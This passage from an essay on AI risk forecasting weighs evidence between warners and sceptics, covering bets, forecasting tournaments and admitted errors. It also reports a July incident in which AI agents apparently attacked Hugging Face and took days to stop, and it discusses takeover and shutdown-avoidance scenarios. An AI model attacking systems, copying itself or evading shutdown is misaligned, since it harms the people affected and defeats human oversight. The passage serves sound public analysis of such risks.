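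Outsiders still depend on the companies for most of this evidence. OpenAI published its own findings about the Hugging Face attack on the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some matters. METR says independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data to find the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes another test, retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

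Warners have also had to explain some evidence that seems to go against them. In a well-known example from 2014, Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Today's models seldom misunderstand a request that badly. This doesn't refute Bostrom's example, because he had allowed that the machine might understand what people meant and not care, but popular versions of the argument relied on machines taking requests too literally to understand what people meant.

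### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

An outsider who has seen AI improve faster than expected, and misbehave roughly as predicted, may wonder whether they should now believe the warnings about extinction. One test comes from the tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

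Some arithmetic shows why good predictions about abilities and behaviour can leave the last question open. Treat the risk of catastrophe as the product of three probabilities: that AI becomes capable enough to take control, that such a system tries to, and that people fail to stop it. Using invented numbers, suppose a warner and a sceptic start here:

| | Capable enough | Tries to take control | People fail to stop it | Risk |
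|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 20% | 1% | 0.08% |

Suppose that events prove the warner right about the first two, so that both people put them at 100 per cent. The warner's figure rises to 50 per cent and the sceptic's to 1 per cent, which narrows the gap between them from a factor of 300 to a factor of 50. The sceptic now has good reason to be more worried, and an outsider to take the warner more seriously. But most of the disagreement between the warner and the sceptic was about whether people can recover from mistakes, which is also what LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about.

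The July incident provides a little evidence on this last step, and both sides can use it. People found out and stopped the agents, but it took days, and the agents were much less capable than the systems that the people warning about AI risk fear most.

Skill at the earlier questions may not carry over either. Nardo argues that forecasters who did well on AI mostly took steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. There is no such trend for how governments will react to an emergency, and Nardo thinks politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens.

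### A bet nobody can collect

Someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. No odds make an ordinary bet on it attractive, so refusing one isn't evidence of what that person believes.

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a partial solution in 2017. Caplan, the sceptic, paid Yudkowsky $100 straight away. If AI hasn't destroyed the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Paying the pessimist first lets him use the money before any catastrophe.

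The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. If he had no use for the money before 2030, he should have accepted only if he thought the chance of doom was above 50 per cent. But the bet is also a loan. Repaying double after 13 years is equivalent to interest of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so someone who would otherwise have borrowed at that rate could have accepted without believing in doom at all. The stake is also tiny compared with what either man's reputation is worth to him. Larger bets of this kind would require the sceptic to trust the pessimist to save enough to repay the money, even though the pessimist doesn't expect to be alive when it is due.

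### Tests both sides accepted beforehand

Bets and questions about earlier steps are more useful, provided that the two sides settle the terms before the answer is known. Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance on a list and on how to choose the judges. The 2022 tournament has another set of questions that fall due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Specialists gave that a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. One philosopher's opinion is an odd measure, but all the forecasters knew beforehand that it would be used. Other questions, such as how many people in rich countries are working, depend on official statistics.

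With the 2030 answers, the institute can also check again whether accurate forecasters hold different views about catastrophe, this time over eight years instead of three. The adversarial collaboration's question about whether AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown has the same deadline. The July break-in doesn't settle that question, because the agents weren't trying to do all of those things.

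In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that most existing AI tests would probably soon be too easy, that AI might nevertheless keep failing at mundane tasks, and that AI much more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. High test scores alone therefore shouldn't change either side's mind. A better test is whether AI can reliably handle ordinary errands and office work without supervision, and how quickly businesses allow it to.

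### People who said they were wrong

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had been wrong about the timing and had spoken too broadly, since he had meant only reading scans. Lifland admitted in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two of the tests in the tournament. He and Kokotajlo later paid $500 to a critic who had found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*, but still defended its main conclusion. Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, then changed his mind about how much they implied and wrote about the change.

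Barnett, who had expected slow progress, conceded his bet early. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long doubted that machines would soon match human thinking, said in 2023 that some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had argued that AI would take longer than the companies said, brought his forecast of superintelligence forward to 2030.

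These admissions are hard to make, and they suggest that the people making them care about being right. An admission is more useful if it explains the mistake. Todd identified two errors in his reasoning and says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected them. Lifland and colleagues listed several possible reasons why their model failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic but couldn't decide between them, so readers have less reason to expect their next forecast to be better.
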